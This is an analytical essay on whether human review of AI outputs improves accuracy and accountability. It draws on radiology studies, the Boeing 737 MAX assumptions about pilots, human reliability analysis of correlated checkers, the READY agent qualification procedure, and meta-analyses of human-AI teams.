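This matters for reliability as well as fairness. A supplier that can blame the reviewer has less reason to spend money on lowering the AI's error rate. A reviewer who expects blame for every error she lets through, but none for needless changes, may change more outputs, including correct ones. Elish's case studies don't test these predictions. They also can't show how often operators fail, because an operator who prevents an accident rarely becomes a case study. Defenders of review can accept Elish's argument and conclude that reviewers need real control, as Gaube and colleagues do from similar concerns.

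### Remove the AI?

Suppose that Green is right and reviewers often fail. People who accept this have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

Some conclude that nobody should deploy an AI system that needs a reviewer to be safe, because its errors would do too much harm unreviewed and reviewers won't catch enough of them. Green's proposal would rule out a tool whenever an agency's case for it depends on oversight that the agency cannot show to work.

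The claim that reviewers often fail describes an average, and individual reviewers may differ widely from it. In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers each check 1,000 outputs from an AI that errs in 5% of cases, and each spoils 2% of the correct outputs. Two reviewers catch 85% of the errors and the other eight catch about 29%, so the average is 40%. An average reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 19, which hardly seems enough to justify a salary. But each of the two good reviewers cuts the number of errors from 50 to about 27, while each of the other eight raises it to about 55. An employer who measured this would keep the two as reviewers and reassign the other eight.

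This reply from defenders of expert review is a good one where two people can handle the work. Green would presumably answer that a law has to work with the reviewers agencies actually employ. If all ten were needed to get through the files, the two good ones could cover only a fifth of them.

The conclusion also leaves out what happens if the agency does not deploy the AI. If caseworkers alone err in 15% of cases, an AI that errs in 5% still prevents 100 errors per 1,000 cases, even if the reviewer changes nothing. Rejecting the AI would then be a mistake unless its errors were much worse than the caseworkers', as they might be if it wrongly refused the same small group of people every time. If caseworkers err in only 3% of cases, rejecting the AI is clearly right, judging by the number of errors alone. Green's first stage does require the agency to justify the algorithm itself, so a sensible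 version of his proposal would include this comparison.

### Or remove the reviewer?

The opposite conclusion is that people should stop checking AI where it is more accurate than they are. This idea is much older than modern AI. In 1954, Meehl argued for statistical formulas over clinicians' judgment based on about 20 studies, and the formula did at least as well in every one. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to clinicians who had extra information, such as interviews, and still found no advantage for them. His finding weakens the argument that human review helps because experts know things the machine doesn't.

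*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They had no substantial advantage in more than half of the studies, but they cost almost nothing to run, so equal accuracy is still a reason to use them.

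These studies compared clinicians with formulas, and most did not test what happens when a clinician reviews a formula's answer. In-Mind gives the example of "DocBot", an imaginary tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly where doctors manage 80%, and raises the question of how often such doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The two accuracy rates aren't enough to work that out. Among 1,000 patients, DocBot is wrong about 100. If the doctors correct 50 of those, review reduces errors as long as they change fewer than 50 of the 900 correct diagnoses, or about 5.6%, to wrong ones. Doctors who are worse than DocBot overall might achieve this if they overrode it only when they had strong evidence. Replacing every DocBot diagnosis with their own would double the errors from 100 to 200.

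Reviews of this research also suggest that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. If so, a doctor could be more useful supplying observations to the formula than correcting its result. But this only works for facts that the formula takes as inputs, and the broken leg in Meehl's example was not one of them.

In a February 2025 New York Times essay, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that a growing body of research showed AI alone outperforming doctors, even doctors who used AI as a tool. Speaking to Radiology Today, Rajpurkar attributed the failure to automation bias and its opposite, automation neglect, in which radiologists discount the AI's valid findings.

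Their remedy, in an editorial in the journal *Radiology* that July, is to give the AI and the radiologist separate work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes three versions:

- The AI goes first, for example by pulling the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
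- The department allocates cases by complexity and clarity, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Of the three proposed ways to divide work between radiologists and AI, only case allocation removes human review from any cases. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that Rajpurkar and Topol favour this option. In the other two, a radiologist still has to notice when the AI has left something out of the history or got the report wrong. Even under case allocation, radiologists still have to catch the AI's mistakes in the cases they share with it.

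Rajpurkar and Topol are more cautious than people who cite them sometimes suggest. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an account from RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*, Rajpurkar says that neither full integration nor complete automation is best on current evidence, and he asks for pilot programmes with openly shared results. He also co-founded a company that makes radiology AI. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) wants AI to write a comprehensive first report and a supervising physician to review it, which would put the physician back in the position where both biases arise.

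Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, makes the case more bluntly. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* quotes him as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. Its author disagrees but works for a company that sells AI to radiologists, so both sides have a stake in the question.

### What higher average accuracy leaves open

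The argument for removing the reviewer depends on the AI being more accurate, which has not been established in much of radiology. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) found that AI alone was generally comparable to expert radiologists but not consistently better. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review of 21 studies, found that AI helped human readers more consistently than it matched or outperformed them on its own. Eighteen of those studies were retrospective, only one was a randomised trial, and none measured patient outcomes.

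Topol cites a much larger trial of more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists using AI found about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. This is good evidence for giving radiologists AI, but not for replacing them with it.

Even if an AI were clearly more accurate than humans, that would reveal little about its worst errors. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Knowable Magazine that an AI that is more reliable on average will still make some mistakes that humans would not. Tests are poor at finding rare mistakes. An AI that makes a catastrophic error once in every 1,000 scans has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test scans without making any, and such errors would barely change its average accuracy. Sceptics of human review can fairly answer that a tired reviewer may miss these errors too.

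The danger is greatest for scans that the AI clears as normal and no radiologist ever sees, an arrangement that RSNA gives as an example of case allocation. Suppose a hypothetical tool flags 80% of diseased scans and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a screening programme where 50 of 10,000 people have the disease, it clears 8,965 scans and misses the disease in 10 of them, or about one in 900. In a trauma centre where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have a serious problem, the same tool, with the same accuracy on diseased and healthy scans, clears 7,600 scans and misses a problem in 400 of them, or one in 19.

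The systematic review warns about this and concludes that a negative AI result should not be used on its own to rule out a significant finding. Case allocation may still work, but a hospital needs performance figures for its own patients, and for the cases it plans to hand over, before it lets AI handle those cases without a radiologist's review.

Green also rejects simply removing the human, because many government decisions call for judgement about individual circumstances and removing a weak reviewer does not fix a bad algorithm. But he accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the task needs little discretion. He and Rajpurkar hold similar views on those cases.

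### Oversight for accuracy and oversight for accountability

So far the argument has assumed that reviewers are there to correct errors. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for concentrating almost entirely on reducing risk. An organisation may also want a person to explain a decision, hear a challenge to it, or answer for it afterwards, and evidence that reviewers don't improve accuracy doesn't count against these reasons.

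They do, however, call for a different arrangement, in which an official hears appeals and doesn't need to read every output. Suppose that an AI wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 benefit claims, 20 of those people appeal, and the official reverses 16 of the refusals. She has corrected 32% of the wrongful refusals while reading only the files of people who complained, and they may have given her facts that the AI never had. The other 30 people get nothing, perhaps because they didn't know they could appeal. Appeals also miss claims that the AI wrongly granted, because nobody contests those.

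In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the AI. Ji would instead judge oversight by whether the person subject to the decision has the opportunity to understand and question it. By that standard, a reviewer who is excellent at catching errors could still be inadequate if that person can never reach him.

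When the evidence doesn't support their claims about accuracy, defenders of oversight sometimes argue that it provides accountability. That argument is legitimate, but it needs evidence too. A doctor who can't explain DocBot's diagnosis adds no transparency, and one who can't change it offers no real appeal. Her presence may still lead patients to trust the diagnosis more, which is the kind of legitimacy Green worries about. If she has to answer for diagnoses she couldn't understand or change, she becomes what Elish calls a crumple zone. A hospital that wants accountability would do better to name someone who can withdraw the tool, and that person doesn't have to be the one who checks each scan.

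## The case for testing reviewer and AI as one system

Some researchers would test the reviewer and the AI together, in the conditions in which people will use them, because they think people cannot predict the combined error rate from what they know about each separately. Defenders and critics of human review argue mostly about the reviewer, who may be skilled and well supported or rushed and tired. These researchers think that argument cannot settle whether review makes AI systems more reliable.

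Testing a doctor and an AI separately doesn't show how accurate they will be together. Suppose each misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and the final diagnosis is always one of their two. If they make the same mistakes on the same patients, the final error rate is 10% whatever the doctor does. If they err on different patients, they disagree about 200, and the error rate depends on how well the doctor chooses between the two diagnoses. It would be zero if the doctor always chose the right one and 20% if the doctor always chose the wrong one.

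Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example of a failure in which no single part is obviously at fault. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. This could happen even if each part had passed its own test.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Safety engineers have long had to decide how much to rely on a person to step in when a machine fails. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of testing the person's response separately from the failure.

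The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed its nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from such a sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, then examined how Boeing had assessed the risk. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), used preliminary evidence and did not judge the pilots.

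Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it immediately and follow a procedure they knew from memory, which includes switching off the motor that moves the tail. Partly because of this assumption, it classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

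When Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, its engineers simulated only the movement of the tail, leaving out the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to pick out the important problem from several.

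Three crews faced this failure. The NTSB found that each responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, in the same aircraft, the captain switched the motor off and then on again. When the problem returned, he switched it off for good, and the crew landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew seem to have switched the motor off and later switched it back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

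Three flights are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they show that the simulator tests measured the wrong one. A hospital could easily make the same mistake by testing whether radiologists notice AI errors on clear scans in a quiet room. It would learn little about how often they would notice errors on a night when a faulty scanner blurs the images for both them and the AI.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

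### How much credit an operator gets

Chemical companies are more cautious about relying on human operators. In layer of protection analysis, a method they have used since the 1990s, engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply their failure rates. They usually assume that an operator who has to respond to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten. They assume even this much reliability only if the operator has a clear alarm, a defined response and enough time, and if the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem.

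Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years if nobody intervened, and the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years. The operator reduces the frequency to once in 100 years. Equipment such as an automatic shut-off valve has to provide the remaining hundredfold reduction.

The international standard IEC 61511 sets the same tenfold limit on the credit for a plant's ordinary control system, and analysts generally apply that limit to operators who respond to its alarms. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, allows more credit for specially designed alarms but advises against assuming a failure rate below one in 100 for any operator action, however simple.

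A tenfold reduction corresponds to a catch rate of 90%. A company that counts on reviewers to catch 99% of an AI's errors is assuming a miss rate one tenth of what a chemical plant normally assumes for a trained operator with an alarm. Most reviewers have no alarm, because a wrong answer from an AI tends to look like a right one. An operator who shuts down a healthy plant also usually leaves it safe, but a reviewer who changes a correct dose may harm the patient. Much like the chemical engineers, Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management, because it cannot address every risk.

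The best-known figures for checking come from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, circulated a draft for comment, and the final edition came out in 1983. It estimates how often a checker misses another person's error:

| Kind of check | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| Routine check with written materials, such as a checklist | 10% |
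| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| One-off check when something has alerted the checker | 5% |
| Check that requires active work, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second check of a routine task | 50% |

These figures are largely based on judgement and have wide margins. The estimated range for a routine check with written materials is about 2% to 50%. The figures may also be too optimistic for a reviewer of fluent text, because the checkers looked at things like valves and switches, whose correct positions are known.

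If a first checker misses 10% of errors and a second would also miss 10% alone, the handbook's figures give a combined miss rate of 5%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The handbook allows no credit for a third checker.

### Why two checks do not simply multiply

Two checkers who each miss half of all errors will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, and half if they miss the same errors. Most pairs fall somewhere between. If both have the same miss rate *m*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then:

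share missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

For two checkers who each miss 10% of errors, this gives 1% when *r* is 0, but 5.5% when *r* is 0.5.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never meet. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and each checker misses 10% of those, while the other half are subtle and each checker misses 90%. Each checker misses 50% overall. Together they miss 1% of the obvious errors and 81% of the subtle ones. That is 41% overall, rather than the 25% expected if their misses were independent, because the second checker mostly catches errors that the first has already caught.

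According to Kelly and Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers have allowed for this since at least 1967. The 1983 handbook has four levels of dependence between people, from low to complete. For equally good checkers, these correspond to correlations of 0.05, about 0.14, 0.5 and 1. One course exercise assumes the second level for a supervisor who reads out an emergency procedure and the operator who carries it out.

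Checkers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. In a 1991 case that Kelly and Boring include, a physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed a radiotherapy machine from it. The physicist and a doctor then checked the machine's settings against that same chart, so the settings matched, and checking more carefully would not have revealed the error. They discovered it only because a bystander happened to ask how long the treatment would take. The doctor expected about 90 seconds and the physicist more than 400.

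A second case, from 1992, ended much worse. A radiation alarm flashed while a physician was treating a woman for cancer. The physician and three technologists all knew about the alarm but believed it was faulty, and none of them used the portable meter that would have shown whether it was. They sent her back to her nursing home with the radioactive source still in her body, where it stayed for almost four days. She died the day after it came out, and the regulator's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause. If each of the four had independently had a 50% chance of dismissing the alarm, all four would have dismissed it only about 6% of the time. But their judgments were closer to a single decision, because they all relied on the same explanation.

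Likewise, a reviewer who reads the same summary as the AI will probably be misled by the same missing page. A second AI checker may not help much either. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that engineers can't simply multiply the agents' reliabilities.

### What a sound test looks like

A test of the combined system needs three arms: people working alone, the AI working alone, and people reviewing the AI's output. The first two are the baselines described earlier. The AI-alone arm adds little work, because the testers only have to save each output before the reviewer sees it.

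All three arms should use the same kinds of case, but nobody should judge the same case twice within a short time, because memory will affect the second answer. Experts who don't know which arm an answer came from should decide whether it is right. The testers should also decide beforehand how much more a serious error counts than a trivial one, so that they can't choose weights afterwards that favour the result they want.

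The test conditions matter as much as the comparison. If staff will review 80 outputs a shift with interruptions, participants should do the same in the test, with the same screen and procedure. The AI should also be wrong about as often as it is in real use. If half of the outputs in a test set are wrong, reviewers will expect mistakes, and their results will be a poor guide to how they would review a system that errs once in 100 cases.

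Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the exact configuration in use. When someone changes a model, prompt, tool or workflow, the organisation should retest whatever the change may affect. In a combined system, that includes the reviewers. If a department doubles each reviewer's caseload, its old results no longer apply, even if the software hasn't changed.

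One criticism of this view is that a single result for the whole system doesn't show how to improve it. If 4% of reviewed outputs contain errors, the cause could be a poor AI, reviewers who miss its mistakes, or reviewers who spoil its correct answers. The test should record each AI output alongside the final version, so that the testers can calculate *e*, *c* and *f* in the formula for errors after review, using data from the setting where these rates matter.

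### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a combined system handles 3,000 cases without a final error. If its true error rate were 0.1%, a run like this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the result supports an error rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free cases. By the same rule, showing that a catastrophic error occurs less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 cases without one, which few organisations could arrange. For disasters that rare, they have to rely on simulated emergencies and on limits to what the AI can do.

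Most systems will make some errors, which makes the reviewer's catch rate much harder to measure than the overall error rate. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, 3,000 cases contain only about 30 AI errors. A reviewer who catches 15 of them has a measured catch rate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 380 AI errors, or 38,000 cases.

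It may even be unclear whether review reduces errors. Suppose the reviewer removes 20 of the 30 errors and adds 10 new ones, leaving 20. The drop could be due to chance, because if the reviewer's changes were as likely to do harm as good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. The 2,970 or so cases that the reviewer left alone, or changed without affecting whether they were right, provide no evidence about the difference.

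These calculations also treat every case as independent. If ten reviewers handle 300 cases each, one unusually careless reviewer affects 300 results. Even if the correlation between results from the same reviewer is only 0.01, the 3,000 cases provide about as much information as 750 independent ones. A trial with many reviewers who each check a few dozen cases is therefore more informative than one with three reviewers who check 1,000 each, although it may reproduce reviewer fatigue less realistically.

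### Seeded errors

Testers can plant known errors instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that projects images of weapons onto scans of real bags. Some researchers also see planted errors as a way to keep reviewers alert, but here they are used only to measure what share of them reviewers catch.

Planting 30 errors among the 3,000 cases would double the number of errors and reduce the margin of error from 18 points to about 13. Planting 350 would reduce it to five points, but nearly 13% of outputs would then be wrong instead of 1%, so the test would no longer reflect the reviewers' normal work. Planting a few errors a week over a long trial is slower but more realistic.

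The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Suppose testers change digits at random, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors but only 40% of the errors the AI makes. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, a manager would expect 2 uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs when there are really 6. The size of the errors alone can have a large effect on the catch rate. Experts in *EduPanel* flagged between 29% and 55% of the seeded errors, depending on size.

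The AI's own past mistakes make better seeded errors than invented ones do. The reviewers' correction log is a poor source of these mistakes because the ones reviewers caught are probably the easier ones. A full audit of a random sample of outputs is a better source because it also finds the errors that reviewers missed. Somebody has to remove every seeded error before it reaches a patient or client.

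### READY: qualifying an agent with its review policy

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to put this view into practice. It was written mainly by researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services for AI. The paper presents a procedure for deciding whether an organisation can rely on an AI agent combined with a rule for human review. The earlier comparison of two systems that had almost equal accuracy but needed very different amounts of review comes from this paper.

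They tried it on audits of medical records. An agent might have to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical standard, gives one of four verdicts (yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate") and states how confident it is. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run each agent on 750 cases and compare its verdicts with reference verdicts. With 16 agents, this made 12,000 runs.
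2. Using a random half of the cases, choose a confidence threshold below which verdicts go to a human reviewer. The chosen threshold is the one that requires the least review while reaching 81% reliability, five points above the real target of 76%.
3. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases.
4. Qualify the agent and its review rule only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range is at least 76%.

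The combined system's reliability is the share of verdicts accepted without review times their accuracy, plus the share reviewed times the reviewer's success rate. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would reach the right verdict in 90% of the cases they received, and did not measure the actual rate.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases reviewed | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success that would qualify |
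|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. By the formula, about 84% of the verdicts accepted without review were right for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy of the 16 agents but was the only one that failed to qualify, because so few of its cases went to a person that even a perfect reviewer could not have raised its lower bound to 76%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a person.

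Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen rules qualified on the new cases with the five-point margin in the second step, compared with only 46% without it. A threshold often does worse on new cases than on the ones used to choose it, which is a strong argument for testing it on fresh cases.

The results also depended on how success was defined. In about 22% of the runs, the agent made a serious error in reaching its verdict, though some of those verdicts were right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to about 70%.

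This is a good test of the AI and the rule for choosing cases, but it only assumes how well the reviewer performs. That assumption is demanding because the rule sends the hardest cases to review. By a rough calculation that combines figures from both halves of the data, Sonnet 5 was right in only about 46% of the cases it sent to review. If reviewers spoil 2% of those correct verdicts, they must correct about 83% of the wrong ones to be right in 90% of the cases they review. Clinicians may manage this, but in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion on low-confidence questions found the right answer less than 30% of the time.

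Chatrath and colleagues report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each result still holds (last column of the table). By the same rough calculation, Sonnet 5's review rule would still qualify if reviewers corrected only about 42% of its errors, while GPT-5.6-Luna's would fail if reviewers were even slightly weaker than assumed. When the researchers lowered the assumed success rate to 80% and chose new thresholds, nine of the 16 agents could qualify only by sending every case to a person. They say future evaluations should measure reviewers directly.

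Their rules for retesting have the same gap. The researchers would rerun the agent if it, its tools or the kinds of case changed, but would recalculate from saved results if only the assumption about reviewers changed. That is reasonable when reviewers are represented by an assumed number, but an organisation that had measured its reviewers would need to measure them again after a change in staff or workload. The target is also modest, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. The researchers did not test the procedure's optional limit on severe failures in this study.

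### The cost of testing and the problem of being watched

The obvious objection is that this testing takes too long. If each case takes six minutes, 3,000 cases in the human-alone arm and 3,000 in the combined arm take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one specialist's full-time work, not counting the time needed to decide which answers were right. An organisation that updates its AI every month could not repeat the test for each update.

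Some questions don't need the full test. To find out whether review improves on the AI alone, an auditor has to read only the outputs that reviewers changed, because the others are the same with or without review. In the invented case, the overloaded reviewer changes about 39 of 3,000 outputs. An auditor who spent half an hour on each, without knowing which version was the AI's, would finish in about 20 hours and would find that roughly 30 of the changes made the output worse. This check is quick enough to repeat after every major update, but it doesn't measure how well people would perform without the AI, or the catch rate, which also requires a sample of unchanged outputs.

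A supplier could also run one large trial and share the results, leaving each customer to check whether its own reviewers perform similarly. How much to spend should depend on the stakes. A full trial makes sense for software that reads cancer scans in 50 hospitals, but not for a tool that suggests email subject lines.

The other objection is harder to answer. People who know they are being tested tend to take more care, so a trial may show a higher catch rate than the same reviewers achieve in their normal work. They may also change more outputs to look diligent, which would raise the false-override rate. A trial could therefore overstate or understate how well reviewers normally perform.

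Testers can reduce the problem by running the trial during normal work for several months, so the novelty wears off, and by telling staff that some errors are planted without saying which. They should also compare the trial results with records from ordinary work. If reviewers spent six minutes on each case and overrode 5% of outputs during the trial, but spend two minutes and override 1% a few months later, the trial results no longer reflect how they work.

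## Whether people and AI together beat AI alone

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. All were published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several tasks or interfaces, so the analysis covers 370 separate comparisons.

### The average result

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the team converted every result to one scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), with a small correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

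| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

So AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone than they did together. That average is a poor forecast for any particular office because about 98% of the variation around the −0.23 reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

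In the experiment on fake hotel reviews described earlier, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and people with the AI 69%. A company that knew the AI was better would therefore lose 4 points by involving people. But if it didn't know which was better, using both would avoid the risk of choosing people alone and losing 18 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task know better when to trust themselves, which would explain why combinations gained where people were stronger. Part of the pattern could also arise if people give their own opinion too much weight whatever the task. Because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, this would reduce performance only a little where they were stronger but a lot where the AI was. The meta-analysis can't separate the two explanations, but later experiments offer some evidence.

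### What those experiments leave out

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the AI systems studied were simple classifiers that predate today's language models. But the pattern has held so far, as the 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro's team also found that people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 health care studies and found that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

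The range of tasks is also narrow. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing between fixed options, and the average *g* against the stronger partner was −0.27. About 10% involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and the average was +0.19. That positive result could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Someone who edits an AI's draft may therefore do better than someone who accepts or rejects its answers.

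Few of the experiments tested human review as an organised safeguard. A typical participant saw the AI's answer and made a single judgement, in a laboratory or online, and some experiments used as few as 15 different items. A hospital reviewer can usually gather more evidence before deciding. These results are good evidence that showing people an AI's answer is not enough, but weak evidence about trained reviewers with time and authority.

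Most participants never learned whether they had been right, either. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers on these experiments. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone where researchers both gave people feedback on outcomes and explained the AI's answers, but not where they gave explanations without feedback. This makes sense, because people can hardly learn when to distrust a system if nobody tells them when it was wrong. But the studies being compared also differed in other ways, so experiments that vary the feedback itself are still needed.

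### Why radiologists gained little

Experts might do better than online volunteers. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of each possible finding. With each X-ray, they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

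The public data cover 227 radiologists and 324 patients, in three designs that Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, describes:

- 159 radiologists read some patients' X-rays with AI and different patients' X-rays without it.
- 33 radiologists read each X-ray under all four combinations of AI and history, in separate sessions.
- 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then read the same ones again with it.

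The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The benefit from the history supports the argument that experts can use evidence the AI lacks. The predictions did not help because of how the radiologists used them, and Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes.

Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Suppose a patient has an even chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist's own reading puts the odds at 4 to 1 for pneumonia, and independent evidence from the AI, on its own, puts them at 9 to 1 against. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 9, or about a 31% chance of pneumonia. If the radiologist gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, its 9 to 1 counts as only 3 to 1. She then arrives at 4 to 3, or 57%, and diagnoses pneumonia even though the combined evidence is against it.

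They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. Suppose the radiologist and the AI both put the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1. If they relied on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both relied on the same shadow, the AI's prediction would add nothing and the odds would stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who overlooks this becomes too confident when the AI agrees with her.

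The two mistakes may partly cancel out on average, since one gives the AI too little influence and the other too much, but they don't cancel out in each case. If the radiologist gives the AI's prediction half weight, two readings of 4 to 1 combine to 8 to 1, or 89%. That is too low if the readings are based on separate evidence and too high if they are based on the same shadow. To get both cases right, the radiologist has to know what the AI's prediction is based on.

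Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both together. Pranav Rajpurkar, who argues for such a division of labour, co-wrote the paper.

### Second looks at the radiology data

Several teams have since reanalysed the data. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the data with a new experiment in which the AI gave qualitative recommendations instead of precise probabilities, and finds that people gave the AI too little weight in both. In the new experiment, people gave the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be, and less the more confident they were in their first opinion. Weighting the AI this way would be sensible if those beliefs were accurate.

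Martin examined which radiologists benefited from AI. He converted each probability into a yes or no and compared it with the judgment of a panel of five experts. On 15 findings, average accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, so the AI removed roughly one error in 19. This small gain is consistent with the original finding of no improvement on average, because Agarwal and colleagues used a different measure, which was how far each probability was from the right answer.

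Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate, and also if their confidence better matched their accuracy, with the other trait held equal in each comparison. A difference of one standard deviation in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain, which is at least as large as the average gain. The association with well-matched confidence was weaker in several of Martin's checks, and neither association shows that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help. Still, it makes sense that good advice would most help radiologists who are less accurate and know it.

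Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, compared radiologists using an AI system with the same system alone on each of two findings. They scored each probability by its closeness to the right answer, with 1 as a perfect score. For airspace opacity, in which part of the lung looks white because something has replaced the air, radiologists with AI did better, scoring 0.771 against 0.697 for the AI alone. For abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest, they did worse, scoring 0.743 against 0.768. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) reports similarly mixed results across the wider set of findings.

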